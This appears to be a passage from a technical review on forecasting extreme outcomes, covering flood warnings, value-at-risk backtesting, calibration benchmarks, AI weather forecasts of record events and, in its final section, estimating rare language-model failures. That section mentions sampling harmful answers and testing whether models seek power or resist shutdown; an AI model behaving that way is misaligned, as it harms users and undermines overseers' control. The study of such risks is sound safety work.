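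However, four floods are weak evidence of the rule's reliability. A rule that catches only half of such floods would still have a 6% chance of catching four out of four. Four floods are also too few to tell whether the predicted probabilities were accurate, because the 95% interval for the expected number of floods runs from 1.1 to 10.2.

The same four episodes are stronger evidence against the static estimate. If the 100-year level had been right, 57 years would bring 0.57 such episodes on average, and four or more only about 0.3% of the time. The Swiss Federal Office for the Environment reports a break in the river's extreme flows in the 1990s, with no clear cause. The later conformal study of the same river ended its test in 1999 for this reason. The network continued to give warnings after the break. Its inputs include recent rain and flow, so it can respond if dangerous conditions become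 more or less frequent, but it would not automatically adapt if the same conditions began to produce larger floods.

Comparing methods on the 2005 flood alone would run into the forecaster's dilemma, because it selects a case by its outcome. Still, one comparison helps explain why the network did well. A version with a changing 80% quantile but fixed σ and ξ never reached the warning threshold during the flood. The network also fitted the excesses in the validation years better than that version did, and this evidence does not depend on singling out the flood.

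Counting exceedances of the predicted quantiles did not distinguish good models from poor ones. The network was fairly well calibrated over the test period, with slightly more exceedances than predicted, but methods that ignored the weather were also fairly well calibrated. Pasche and Engelke therefore rely on simulations to rank the methods, and the simulated river may differ from the real one.

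Official forecasters warned too late in 2005, partly because they did not trust the extreme rainfall in their own forecasts. Their exact forecasts are not available, so Pasche and Engelke could not score the network against them.

### How banks backtest value-at-risk

Financial risk managers routinely count exceedances. A bank forecasts its value-at-risk for the next day, and the backtest records an exception whenever the actual loss is larger. Over 250 trading days, a correct forecast produces 2.5 exceptions on average at the 99% level and 6.25 at the 97.5% level. Under the Basel rules, a bank with too many exceptions in a year must hold more capital against market risk.

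One year is too short to judge reliably whether a bank's 99% forecast is correct. Suppose a supervisor intervenes when a bank has five or more exceptions in 250 days. If days are independent, a bank with a correct forecast triggers intervention about 11% of the time, while a bank whose true exception rate is 2% avoids it about 44% of the time.

Three standard tests look for different faults:

- Kupiec's test compares the number of exceptions with the expected number.
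- Christoffersen's test also checks whether an exception makes another one more likely the next day.
- The dynamic quantile test of Engle and Manganelli checks whether any information available the day before, such as recent exceptions or the forecast itself, helps to predict an exception.

None of these tests uses the size of a loss. Partly for this reason, the Basel Committee decided to replace value-at-risk with expected shortfall as its standard measure of market risk. For a Gaussian, expected shortfall at the 97.5% level is 2.34 standard deviations, almost the same as the 99% value-at-risk of 2.33. For a Student-t with ν = 3 and the same variance, expected shortfall is 2.91 and value-at-risk is 2.62.

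A network cannot learn expected shortfall directly, because no score identifies it on its own. Yu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Neural Expected Shortfall Regression with Tail-Robustness*, get around this with two networks. Written for losses, the first network predicts the quantile q(x) at level p, and the second predicts the average of

Z = q(x) + max(y − q(x), 0)/(1 − p)

If q(x) is right, this average equals the expected shortfall. Small errors in q(x) barely change it, because raising q(x) slightly adds as much to the first term as it takes from the average of the second.

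Z multiplies each excess by 1/(1 − p), which is 40 at the 97.5% level, so a few huge losses can dominate a squared-error fit. Yu and colleagues replace squared error with the Huber loss, which grows only linearly beyond a cut-off. This stabilises training but biases the estimate downwards, because it reduces the influence of the largest losses, which are part of what expected shortfall measures. To limit this bias, they raise the cut-off as the sample grows. Their real data are on extreme rainfall, so the results do not show how the method would perform in markets.

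### Value-at-risk on US stocks, 2018 to 2024

Schmitt (2026), in *Taming Tail Risk in Financial Markets*, compared a machine-learning forecaster with two classical ones. The data are daily returns from 1990 to 2024 on the CRSP index, which covers the US stock market, and on sixteen portfolios grouped by industry or by company size and valuation. The test covers the last 1,751 days and includes the crash of 2020. The three forecasters are:

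- Historical simulation, which uses the empirical quantile of the last 500 days of losses.
- GARCH-t, which updates its volatility estimate after every return and assumes Student-t shocks.
- Gradient-boosted trees, which predict the quantile from recent returns and volatility.

All three methods had far too many exceptions on the index. Against a target of 1%, the exception rate was 1.83% for historical simulation, 1.94% for GARCH-t and 4.05% for the trees. At the 97.5% level, where the target is 2.5%, the rates were 3.71%, 3.88% and 6.80%.

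The most flexible model therefore did worst. A plausible reason is that a quantile model at the 99% level learns mainly from the few losses near or above that level, whereas GARCH-t uses every return to estimate volatility and then computes the quantile from a Student-t distribution. The test covered one design with a handful of inputs and used boosted trees rather than neural networks, so it does not settle whether learned models can beat classical ones.

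Schmitt then corrected each forecaster with conformal prediction. The score for each past day is the loss minus the predicted value-at-risk, and the method adds a high quantile of these scores to the next forecast as a buffer. Ordinary conformal prediction treats all past days alike, but markets change, so Schmitt gives each past day i a weight on day t of

w_i = e^(−λ(t−i)) · e^(−‖z_i − z_t‖²/(2h²))

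The first factor gives more weight to recent days, and the second to days when z, a pair of measures of recent volatility, was close to its current value. Without the second factor, the weights depend only on time. The table compares both versions with adaptive conformal inference, which raises or lowers the buffer in response to its recent exceptions. Each cell gives the exception rate at the 99% level, followed by the average value-at-risk as a percentage of the portfolio.

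| Forecaster | Uncorrected | Adaptive | Time-weighted | Time and volatility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical simulation | 1.83%, 3.4 | 1.48%, 4.6 | 0.86%, 4.9 | 0.63%, 5.2 |
| GARCH-t | 1.94%, 2.6 | 1.14%, 3.3 | 0.86%, 3.3 | 0.63%, 3.8 |
| Boosted trees | 4.05%, 2.0 | 1.14%, 3.8 | 0.91%, 3.8 | 0.80%, 3.1 |

Every correction brought the rate closer to 1%, but the differences between corrections are harder to interpret. A correct forecast would produce 17.5 exceptions on average in 1,751 days, and any count from 11 to 26 passes Kupiec's test at the 5% level. All nine corrected rates in the table correspond to counts within that range.

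The weighted versions had fewer exceptions than intended, partly because of how they choose the buffer. They set it to the quantile of the scores at level 0.99 · (1 + 1/W), capped at 1, where W is the total weight on past days. If W is below 99, the level reaches the cap and the buffer is the largest score in the window. With λ = 0.01, W cannot be much above 99 however long the window is. When Schmitt raised λ to 0.01 for historical simulation, exceptions fell to 0.29% and the average value-at-risk rose to 7.4%.

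Schmitt also proves an upper bound on the miss rate that holds for any weights, provided that the scores are independent given the path of market volatility. The bound is the target rate plus twice the weighted average distance between past and present score distributions, where distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. An average distance of half a percentage point raises the bound from 1% to 2%, so the theorem gives little assurance for a 1% target when markets are changing.

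### Why exceptions cluster

Market volatility is persistent, so large losses tend to follow large losses. Suppose returns are Gaussian and a forecaster sets the 99% value-at-risk at 2.33 times the usual standard deviation. If volatility doubles and the forecast does not change, the daily chance of an exception, a loss larger than the value-at-risk, rises from 1% to 12%. Exceptions then cluster until the forecast adjusts.

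Historical simulation adjusts slowly because its 99% quantile is roughly the fifth-largest of 500 losses, and it takes several new large losses to move that far. Adaptive corrections also lag, because they widen the buffer only after exceptions occur. On the most volatile fifth of days, historical simulation had an exception rate of 2.29% with the adaptive correction, 1.14% with time weighting and 0.86% with both weights. These rates correspond to only eight, four and three exceptions.

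The sixteen portfolios showed the same order, with average rates of 1.64%, 1.21% and 0.82% on volatile days, against 3.55% without correction. Schmitt tuned the method once on the index and applied it to the portfolios unchanged, which guards against tuning to each series. But the portfolios all went through the same crises, so they provide much less independent evidence than sixteen unrelated series would.

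A forecaster that reacts quickly can have more exceptions on calm days than on volatile ones. With GARCH-t and the adaptive correction, the exception rate on the index was 0.29% on the most volatile fifth of days and 2.85% on the calmest fifth. Schmitt sorts days by volatility up to the previous day, so the day of the first shock after a quiet spell counts as calm, and that is also when GARCH-t's forecasts are lowest.

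A buffer can correct the number of exceptions without correcting their timing. Historical simulation failed the dynamic quantile test on the index under every correction, and at the 99% level it passed on at most one of the 16 portfolios with any correction. GARCH-t passed on four portfolios uncorrected and on 13 with either weighted correction. Schmitt concludes that a conformal layer complements a model of changing risk but cannot replace it.

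### General-purpose forecasters at the 10% and 90% levels

Time-series foundation models are networks that train on many kinds of series and then forecast new ones without retraining. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested the calibration of five of them on six datasets, including hourly counts of online reviews, blood glucose readings and monthly patent filings. For each quantile level from 0.1 to 0.9, they measured the absolute gap between that level and the share of outcomes at or below the predicted quantile, then averaged the gaps.

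The foundation models did well. Their average gap on the reviews was 0.012 to 0.015, compared with 0.061 for N-BEATS, a neural network trained on that dataset, and 0.176 for ARIMA, a classical method. On most datasets the gap was near or below 0.05. The exception was patents, where every model had a gap above 0.15.

Adler and colleagues checked the tails separately, using only the 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles. The foundation models were generally well calibrated there too, although a model that was overconfident overall was even more overconfident at these levels. Adler and colleagues leave levels such as 0.001 and 0.999 to later work.

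An absolute gap is also a poor measure further into the tail. If outcomes exceed a predicted 99.9% quantile 1% of the time instead of 0.1%, the model has understated the risk by a factor of ten, but the gap is only 0.009, which would look excellent by the standard of the main test.

Adler and colleagues also attached different output heads to the same networks. Quantile, Student-t and mixture heads were about equally well calibrated, while Gaussian heads were worse because their intervals were too wide. Heads with similar calibration at these levels can still have very different tails.

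Some of these models make long forecasts by predicting a block of future values, feeding the predictions back in as if they were data, and then predicting the next block. All the models that did this were overconfident over 256 steps. The best-calibrated way of feeding predictions back was to simulate 100 separate futures, but 100 simulations are too few to estimate a quantile much beyond the 99% level.

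### Tabular models and the worst-covered inputs

Prior Labs tested TabPFN-3's quantile forecasts on the regression datasets of TabArena, a public benchmark, averaging the pinball loss over quantile levels from 0.1 to 0.9. TabPFN-3 ranked first, ahead of boosted trees, quantile forests, linear quantile regression and TabICLv2. Prior Labs takes this as evidence of well-calibrated distributions, but pinball loss rewards both calibration and narrow forecasts, so the ranking shows only that TabPFN-3 combined the two better than its competitors.

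*TABRELIBENCH* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured calibration directly on 81 regression datasets, with at most 5,000 training rows and 5,000 test rows per split. The main test uses 90% prediction intervals, with repeats at 80%, 85% and 95%. If a 95% interval leaves out equal shares on both sides, its upper end is the 97.5% quantile, the highest level that any of these three benchmarks reaches.

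The seven tabular foundation models that predict distributions covered close to 90% of outcomes without any correction, with narrower intervals than older methods with similar coverage. Zhao and colleagues then searched for a slab of inputs between two parallel boundaries where coverage was especially poor, and measured coverage there on held-out rows. Every model had lower coverage in the slab than overall, although the gap was small for the best models. Conformal corrections did not reliably close this gap, and some that adapt to the inputs produced infinite intervals more often as the target coverage rose.

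Even on datasets where the models predicted well, their intervals did not consistently have the right coverage. Coverage errors were most strongly associated with few training rows or few rows per input variable.

These models can easily be well calibrated near the centre of a distribution but unreliable in the tail. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2025) explain in *TabPFN* that an earlier version, TabPFN v2, learned to approximate Bayesian prediction from about 130 million synthetic datasets drawn from a prior over systems of cause-and-effect equations. A user's table can correct that prior near the centre, but it usually has too few extreme rows to correct it in the tail.

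### What a pass at 90% implies about 99.9%

A forecast whose tail is much too light can look too cautious at the levels these benchmarks use. Suppose outcomes follow a Student-t distribution with ν = 3, and the forecast is a Gaussian with the correct mean and variance. The table shows how often outcomes exceed the Gaussian's quantiles.

| Predicted quantile | Intended exceedance rate | Actual rate | Actual divided by intended |
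|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 5.7% | 0.57 |
| 95% | 5% | 3.3% | 0.65 |
| 97.5% | 2.5% | 2.1% | 0.85 |
| 99% | 1% | 1.4% | 1.4 |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.64% | 6.4 |
| 99.99% | 0.01% | 0.38% | 38 |

An evaluator who checks no further than the 97.5% level would conclude that the Gaussian overstates the risk of large outcomes, and might narrow it. Its 80% interval contains 89% of outcomes, which may be why the Gaussian heads in the time-series study seemed underconfident. The 99% level used in a value-at-risk backtest is far enough into the tail for the Gaussian to understate risk, but the error there is small. Over 1,751 independent days, the Gaussian would produce about 24 exceptions and pass Kupiec's test about 70% of the time.

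Strong results at the 10% and 90% levels support using these models for decisions that depend on ordinary variation, such as how much stock to order, and rule out some gross errors in the spread of the forecasts. But they provide almost no evidence about one-in-a-thousand outcomes, because a model's forecast distribution could be entirely different beyond its 90% quantile without affecting these results.

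The benchmarks contain enough data to go further. The test period for the reviews has nearly three million hourly outcomes, so a correct 99.9% quantile would be exceeded about 2,900 times, although many of those exceedances would share a cause. The 81 datasets in TabReliBench together have up to 405,000 test rows in each split, which would give up to about 400 exceedances at the same level. That is enough to check both the frequency and the sizes of exceedances across the pooled datasets, but each dataset would have at most about five, too few to check it separately.

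## AI weather forecasts of record-breaking events

Weather forecasting provides the best evidence on how learned models handle outcomes beyond their training range, because forecasters issue predictions for hundreds of thousands of places twice a day and learn the outcomes within days. Most AI weather models are trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. Researchers can also use ERA5 to find the historical maximum for every place and calendar month, identify each later event that broke a record, and check what the models predicted.

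### Records in 2020

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared three AI models that each issue a single forecast, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the high-resolution physical model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The records covered 1979 to 2017. Counting each grid cell separately at midnight and noon UTC, the weather over land in 2020 broke heat records 162,751 times, cold records 32,991 times and wind records 53,345 times.

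The AI models mostly had smaller errors than HRES across all cases, but HRES had smaller errors on record-breaking events at almost every lead time, especially short ones. The AI models forecast too few records and underestimated how far the weather would exceed the old ones. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the old record was broken, as if each forecast had a soft ceiling near the local record. They also tended to miss the same records, so consulting several of them would do little to prevent a miss.

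Zhang and colleagues concluded that these models have a structural problem with extrapolation, and expected probabilistic AI models to share it because they learn from the same historical data.

### Training without the strongest cyclones

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, controlled what a model had seen in training, which a test on records does not do. They retrained the AI model FourCastNet without any sample that had a sea-level pressure below 988 hectopascals anywhere in the tropics, which removed a quarter of the training data. Stronger cyclones have lower central pressure, so the removed samples included the storms of roughly Category 3 to 5. A control version lost as many samples at random but kept all the strong storms. The test used 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970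 hectopascals, roughly Category 5.

The control version forecast these storms about as well as a version trained on all the data, although both somewhat underestimated their strength. The version trained without strong storms forecast almost no cyclones with pressures below 980 hectopascals. When started from a storm stronger than any in its training data, it predicted that the storm would weaken. None of its forecasts reached the lowest observed pressures, and the few that fell to 970 hectopascals did so because the simulation was breaking down. Yet its scores for global weather and weak cyclones matched those of the other versions, so ordinary validation would not have revealed the problem.

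Removing strong storms in only one ocean basin from the training data harmed the forecasts much less. A version trained without strong western Pacific storms still predicted strong storms there, and for 3 of 13 it did about as well as the version trained on all the data. It had presumably learned from strong cyclones in other basins. Deep low-pressure systems outside the tropics, which remained in every training set, did not help, probably because different physical processes drive them.

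Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, found a similar pattern in rainfall. In April 2024 a storm brought the Dubai area 60 mm of rain in 12 hours. The maximum there in the training data was 33 mm, but GraphCast predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead. Storms of the same type had already produced that much rain elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere. The researchers then capped rain from such storms outside Dubai at 30 mm in the data and trained GraphCast further on it. The model's Dubai forecast fell to just over 30 mm.

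The extra training hid the heavier storms from GraphCast but also taught it an upper limit on rainfall, so it is weaker evidence about extrapolation than retraining from scratch. It does show that rain in other places affects the forecast for Dubai, so a local record can still be within the range of a global model's training data.

Underestimates also occur well inside the training range. For the five heaviest storms of this type from 2020 to 2023, each with more than 90 mm in 12 hours, GraphCast's five-day forecasts peaked between 30 and 60 mm, although its training data included a storm with 126 mm. Averaging, rather than a ceiling at the training maximum, can explain these errors.

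### Why an average looks too low

A model trained on squared error learns to predict the mean of the possible outcomes. Suppose that on many days the correct predictive distribution for the noon temperature is Gaussian, with a mean of 38°C and a standard deviation of 2°C, and that the local record is 40°C. The ideal point forecast is 38°C on all of these days.

| Days examined | Share of days | Average temperature | Average error of the ideal forecast |
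|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 38.0°C | 0 |
| Above 40°C | 16% | 41.1°C | −3.1°C |
| Above 42°C | 2.3% | 42.7°C | −4.7°C |
| Above 44°C | 0.13% | 44.6°C | −6.6°C |

The ideal forecast never predicts a record, and its error grows almost in proportion to the margin by which the record is broken. Zhang and colleagues attributed these patterns to a failure of extrapolation, but here they come entirely from examining only the hot days, as in the forecaster's dilemma. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) prove more generally in *Beyond the record* that, for fixed forecast information, the ideal mean forecast is too low on average over outcomes above any threshold, and that raising the threshold never shrinks the shortfall.

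This argument doesn't explain why HRES did better on the same records. If HRES, which is a single simulation, were one random draw from the correct distribution, it would predict a record on 16% of days, which is the right frequency. But on the days when the record was broken, the draw would still average 38°C, because it doesn't depend on the outcome. Its average error on those days would equal that of the ideal mean forecast, and its root-mean-square error would be larger, at 3.8°C against 3.2°C.

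HRES must therefore have had some other advantage on those days. It may have contained more information about them, it may have produced too many extremes, or the comparison may have favoured it.

There is good evidence that the choice of reference data mattered for temperature. Following common practice, Zhang and colleagues scored the main AI models against ERA5 and HRES against the Centre's operational analysis, the estimate of current conditions from which HRES forecasts start. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the 2020 test on a coarser grid and scored every model against the same data. For the same two-day forecasts of the same ERA5 heat records, HRES had a root-mean-square error of 2.27°C against ERA5 and 0.87°C against the operational analysis. The three AI models had errors of 1.4 to 1.5°C against either dataset, so switching from ERA5 to the operational analysis moved HRES from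 behind all three to ahead of them.

Zhang and colleagues had anticipated some of these objections and also compared HRES with a version of GraphCast fine-tuned on the operational analysis, using that analysis as the reference for both. HRES still did better, even when they avoided the forecaster's dilemma by selecting cases in which both models had forecast a record. Van Velthoven and colleagues selected cases in the same way, with AI models trained on ERA5, and found that the ranking for heat again depended on the reference.

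The evidence that AI models have a real weakness is stronger for wind. HRES had smaller errors than the AI models on observed wind records, regardless of which dataset was used to define the records or measure the errors. But HRES forecast 4,438 wind records two days ahead, while ERA5 contained 2,676, and a test on observed extremes favors a model that forecasts too many records. When both HRES and an AI model forecast a wind record, the AI models had smaller errors against ERA5.

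### Four AI ensembles beyond the record

A probabilistic forecast can give a record a substantial probability even if the forecast's mean is well below the record. Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four AI ensembles with the Centre's 50-member physical ensemble over land in 2022, at lead times of two to ten days. The AI ensembles were ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast, WeatherNext 2 and GenCast-mini, a small version of Google DeepMind's GenCast. The researchers took the records from ERA5 for 1979 to 2021.

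They measured how far an outcome went beyond a record by dividing the margin by the standard deviation, across years, of that month's most extreme value at that place. They then scored all cases with a threshold-weighted CRPS, setting the threshold first at the old record and then at values beyond it. The table shows how much better the AI ensembles scored than the physical ensemble on two-day forecasts.

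| Extreme | Records broken | Improvement, threshold at the record | Broken by over two standard deviations | Improvement, threshold at that depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 5,129 | 18% to 34% | 28 | 55% to 62% |
| Cold | 1,665 | 34% to 41% | 203 | 20% to 42% |
| Wind, GenCast-mini | 2,971 | −29% | 200 | −37% |
| Wind, other three | 2,971 | 16% to 19% | 200 | positive |

The AI models' advantage over the physical ensemble shrank with lead time. At the old record, the ten-day advantage was 2% to 10% for heat and 9% to 17% for cold. For deep wind records at ten days, U-Cast and WeatherNext 2 scored about 5% worse than the physical ensemble, and only ArchesWeatherGen scored better.

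Much of the learned models' growing advantage for heat comes from the physical ensemble's false alarms, so it is weaker evidence of successful extrapolation than it appears. Two days ahead, the ensemble forecast more than eight times as many deep heat records as occurred. U-Cast and GenCast-mini forecast more than twice as many as occurred, while ArchesWeatherGen and WeatherNext 2 forecast about a third too few. At the old record, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement came from cases in which no record was broken.

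Avoiding false alarms matters because people stop heeding a system that warns too often, but it is a different skill from predicting the records that do occur. The physical ensemble may also have been at a disadvantage, because its model has a slightly different climate from ERA5, which was used to define the records. Where the model is slightly warmer than ERA5, it will repeatedly forecast heat records that do not occur in ERA5.

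The results for cold are better evidence of skill on the events themselves. On the 203 deep cold records, all four AI ensembles had lower (better) weighted scores than the physical ensemble, and WeatherNext 2's score was about half the physical ensemble's. But for deep wind records at ten days, WeatherNext 2 forecast about five times as many as occurred, and GenCast-mini about seven times as many.

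Changing the reference data changed the rankings here too. WeatherNext 2 was fine-tuned on the operational analysis, while the other three models were trained only on ERA5. When forecasts two days ahead were scored against the operational analysis over all temperatures, WeatherNext 2's CRPS was 31% lower than the physical ensemble's, and the other three models' were 43% to 61% higher. Those three also generally lost their advantage over the physical ensemble for heat at the old record, but mostly regained it for temperatures further above the record.

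### Records above every member

Wessel and colleagues measured how often record heat in 2022 exceeded every member of the ensemble. They tested WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, the operational version of GenCast, up to five days ahead on a grid six times finer in each direction. They scored all forecasts against the operational analysis.

They also included a recalibrated version of the physical ensemble. Using forecasts from 2018 and 2019, they corrected the ensemble's mean and variance separately for each place and lead time, then issued a Gaussian forecast with the corrected values. Weather services routinely make such adjustments. The comparison matters because an AI model can learn similar local corrections from the analysis data it is trained on, while the raw physical ensemble has no such step.

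The table includes the Brier score, which is the squared error of the predicted probability of an event, and the occurrence ratio, which is above 1 when forecasts understate the risk. Both columns are for forecasts three days ahead.

| Forecast | Records above every member | Brier score improvement for records | Occurrence ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical ensemble | 39% to 45% | baseline | 1.48 |
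| Physical ensemble, recalibrated | 9% to 16% | 14% | 0.72 |
| WeatherGen | 11% to 21% | 21% | about 0.95 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9% to 17% | 24% | 0.97 |

Recalibration closed the whole gap in missed records and more than half of the gap in the Brier score. But it overcorrected, and the recalibrated forecasts contained about 40% more records than occurred. The AI ensembles forecast records at close to the right frequency and also predicted the sizes of exceedances well.

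The share of missed records is hard to interpret on its own, because even a perfect ensemble misses some. If a record has probability p and the ensemble has 50 members drawn from the correct distribution, the share of records above every member is

(1 − (1 − p)^51) / (51p)

This is 12% when p is 16%, as in the temperature example, and 60% when p is 2.3%. The right share therefore depends on how predictable the records were. A forecaster can also lower the share by exaggerating, which probably helps explain why the recalibrated ensemble does so well on this measure. The occurrence ratio and the Brier score are better evidence for the AI ensembles.

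In this study too, the ranking of the models depended on the reference data. ERA5 contained 622,799 heat records and the operational analysis 795,818, but only 317,268 appeared in both. The AI ensembles lost their clear lead when scored against ERA5, and the physical ensemble had the better Brier score for records at midnight UTC. An older version of GenCast, trained only on ERA5, clearly beat the physical ensemble when scored against ERA5 but did worse than every other model when scored against the operational analysis.

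Wessel and colleagues therefore checked the 2022 forecasts against 5,778 weather stations. The AI ensembles again had better Brier scores for records, by 7% to 19% at lead times of three and three and a half days. But 50% to 52% of station records exceeded every member of the AI ensembles, compared with 62% to 63% for the physical ensemble. Part of the increase over the gridded comparison is unavoidable, because a thermometer measures one spot while a forecast describes a grid cell more than 20 km across. The station percentages are still the relevant ones for someone who needs a warning for a particular place.

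The same physical ensemble seems to underpredict heat records in this study and greatly overpredict deep ones in the study by Van Velthoven and colleagues. The studies use different grids, reference data and record depths, so both findings may be right, but neither establishes how accurate the ensemble's tail is in general.

### Better tracks, weak winds

Tropical cyclones are still harder for probabilistic models to forecast. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested three AI ensembles on 178 cyclones. For 2025, they compared operational GenCast and FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, with the Centre's physical ensemble. FGN predicted the position better for about 90% of the 41 storms they could score. However, both AI ensembles tended to underestimate peak winds in the first part of the forecast, while the physical ensemble stayed within 10% of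 the operational analysis on average.

The training data is a more likely cause of these weak winds than the choice of storms. ERA5 underestimates cyclone winds, and both AI models were trained on it before being fine-tuned on the operational analysis. Their winds were still biased, though less than ERA5's. The researchers selected storms that reached hurricane strength, which makes any forecast look somewhat weak, but they evaluated the physical ensemble on the same storms. Averaging across possible futures doesn't explain the weak winds, because the researchers took the strongest wind in each simulation before averaging.

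A more recent system supports this explanation. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* presents WeatherNext Cyclones, which learns from a dedicated cyclone database as well as from atmospheric analyses. It predicts storm intensity better than HAFS, a specialised regional model, even though its inputs are far coarser, so a coarse global model does not inevitably predict winds that are too weak. But the system succeeded by learning from better records of strong storms, and its success does not show that it could predict storms stronger than any in those records.

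### How far beyond the past?

Zhang and colleagues expected probabilistic models to fail on record-breaking events, as point-forecast models had, but they were largely wrong about heat and cold over land. No study isolates how much of the improvement comes from probabilistic training, because the newer models also differ from the older ones in design, training period and starting data.

The records in these studies are also less extreme than they may sound. The 162,751 heat records of 2020 make up about one in 1,100 of the cases examined, and records are this common partly because the climate is warming. In the 2022 study by Van Velthoven and colleagues, about two-thirds of heat records exceeded the previous record by less than half a standard deviation. Only 28 of about 4.8 million cases exceeded it by more than two standard deviations, four by more than 2.5, and none by more than three.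 Neighbouring cells often share a heatwave, so those 28 cases may come from just a few events.

Temperature also suits these models because it varies smoothly and its upper tail appears to be light. Wessel and colleagues suggest that even the Gaussian in their recalibrated forecast was too heavy-tailed for record heat. The light tails of diffusion models such as GenCast are then not a problem for temperature, but they could be a serious one for rainfall or flood losses.

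An ensemble's size limits how well it can estimate the probability of rarer events. With 50 members, the smallest nonzero probability a forecast can give by counting members is 2%. Averaged over millions of cases, such forecasts can still predict records at the right overall frequency, as the AI ensembles nearly did. But an individual forecast cannot distinguish a risk of one in a thousand from one in a million unless someone fits a tail distribution to the members.

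The cyclone experiment with FourCastNet is the only test here that removed all comparable events from the training data, and the model failed it. FourCastNet issues single forecasts, so the result does not show how a probabilistic model would perform. Repeating the experiment with one would show whether any ensemble member could still produce a Category 5 storm.

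## Forecasting rare failures of language models

A developer might test a language model on a few thousand queries, and users may then send it billions a day. A failure that occurs in one query in ten million would almost certainly not show up in the test, but would occur about a hundred times in every billion queries. Testing n queries without seeing a failure only rules out failure rates above about 3/n, so the developer has to infer the worst cases from queries that went well.

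A count of failures leaves out some of the information in those queries. A language model usually picks each response at random, so a query that drew an acceptable response still has some probability p of producing the unwanted behaviour. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* describes an experiment with 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. With 10,000 responses sampled at random for each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 18%.

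Some methods extrapolate from the risks of tested queries to those of riskier, untested queries. Others estimate a tiny probability directly, with far fewer samples than counting failures would need.

### A straight line through the ten worst queries

The method in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* is of the extrapolating kind:

1. Draw m test queries from the same source as the future queries, and measure the risk p of each.
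2. Convert each risk into a score, ψ = −log(−log p).
3. Take the ten highest scores. The i-th highest has an estimated survival probability S of i/m.
4. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, to these ten points by least squares. The slope a is negative.
5. For n future queries, find the score at which the line gives S = 1/n, which is ψₙ = −(log n + b)/a.
6. Convert back to a risk, exp(−e^(−ψₙ)). This is the forecast of the highest risk among the n queries.

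The transform removes the ceiling at p = 1. A risk of 1 in 10 billion has a score of −3.1, a risk of 50% has a score of 0.37, and the score grows without limit as the risk approaches certainty. A straight line for log S means that the scores have an exponential tail, the ξ = 0 case of the generalized Pareto distribution (GPD). The researchers call this the Gumbel-tail method, after the distribution of the maximum of many such scores. They motivate ξ = 0 by an analogy with how a model's training loss falls as computing power grows, so it is a plausible but unproven assumption.

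If the slope is −5, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies log p by 0.63. If one test query in 100 has a risk above 10^(−10), the line predicts that one in 1,000 has a risk above 5 in 10 million, one in 100,000 above 0.3%, and one in a million above 2.6%. Because the line never levels off, it always predicts that a large enough set of queries will include one that fails almost every time.

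### How accurate were the forecasts?

To check the forecasts, the researchers needed the true risks of a very large number of queries. They chose 19 kinds of dangerous information and had a model write 100,000 queries for each. They defined failure as the tested model producing one fixed sentence, because the chance of this can be calculated exactly from the model's output probabilities, without sampling. They then compared each forecast with the highest actual risk among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries, for two Claude models and their base versions.

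The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude. The alternative method fits a Gaussian to all the scores, so ordinary queries determine its tail. The middle row uses the probability of a key word instead of the probability of a whole sentence.

| Quantity forecast | Line through the top ten | Gaussian fitted to all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Highest risk among n queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries with a risk above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
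| Chance of at least one failure in n queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The line's forecast of the highest risk was within one order of magnitude of the truth 72% of the time. If the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude comes from the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of more than 3,000.

With 1,000 test queries instead of 100, the line's average error for the highest risk fell from 2.0 to 1.3. The Gaussian's fell only from 2.4 to 2.3, because more data can't do much to correct a tail with the wrong shape. Chance also matters, because the line depends on which ten queries happen to rank highest. Averaging the forecasts from many test sets halved the line's error in the middle row, but a developer normally has only one test set.

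The bottom row matters because many small risks can add up to a likely failure, even when no single query looks dangerous.

Two further experiments were closer to real use. In one, the researchers sampled at least 100 responses per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those with useful harmful content, regardless of wording. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, but the risks were much higher here, which leaves less room for error. In the other, 100,000 system prompts gave a model different roles, and multiple-choice questions tested whether it would seek power or resist being shut down. When none of the test prompts had made the bad answer the more likely one, the line's average error was 0.19, compared with 0.28 for the Gaussian.

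All of these experiments drew the test queries and the future queries from the same source, but real attackers change their queries when the old ones fail. The largest extrapolation was about a thousandfold, whereas going from a thousand queries to a billion requires a millionfold one.

### Why the line usually forecasts too high

The line's forecast was below the actual highest risk in 34% of cases, and the Gaussian's in 72%. The researchers compared these figures with the 50% they would expect from an unbiased method. But the line estimates the level that one query in n exceeds, and the highest of n queries is above that level 63% of the time. A perfect estimate would therefore be too low in 63% of cases, so 34% indicates a strong tendency to over-predict.

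Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, explain where the lean comes from. They split the forecast error, measured on the score scale, into four parts:

error = rank term + curvature term − occupancy term + remainder

The rank term is present even if the tail is perfectly straight. For a given slope a, its average depends only on the number of top scores used to fit the line and the ratio of future queries to test queries. With ten scores, the average is 0.79/|a| for ten times as many future queries as test queries, 1.53/|a| for a hundred times and 2.26/|a| for a thousand times. In the example with a slope of −5, the hundredfold case gives an overshoot of 1.53/5, which turns a true highest risk of 1 in 10,000 into a forecast of about 1 in 900.

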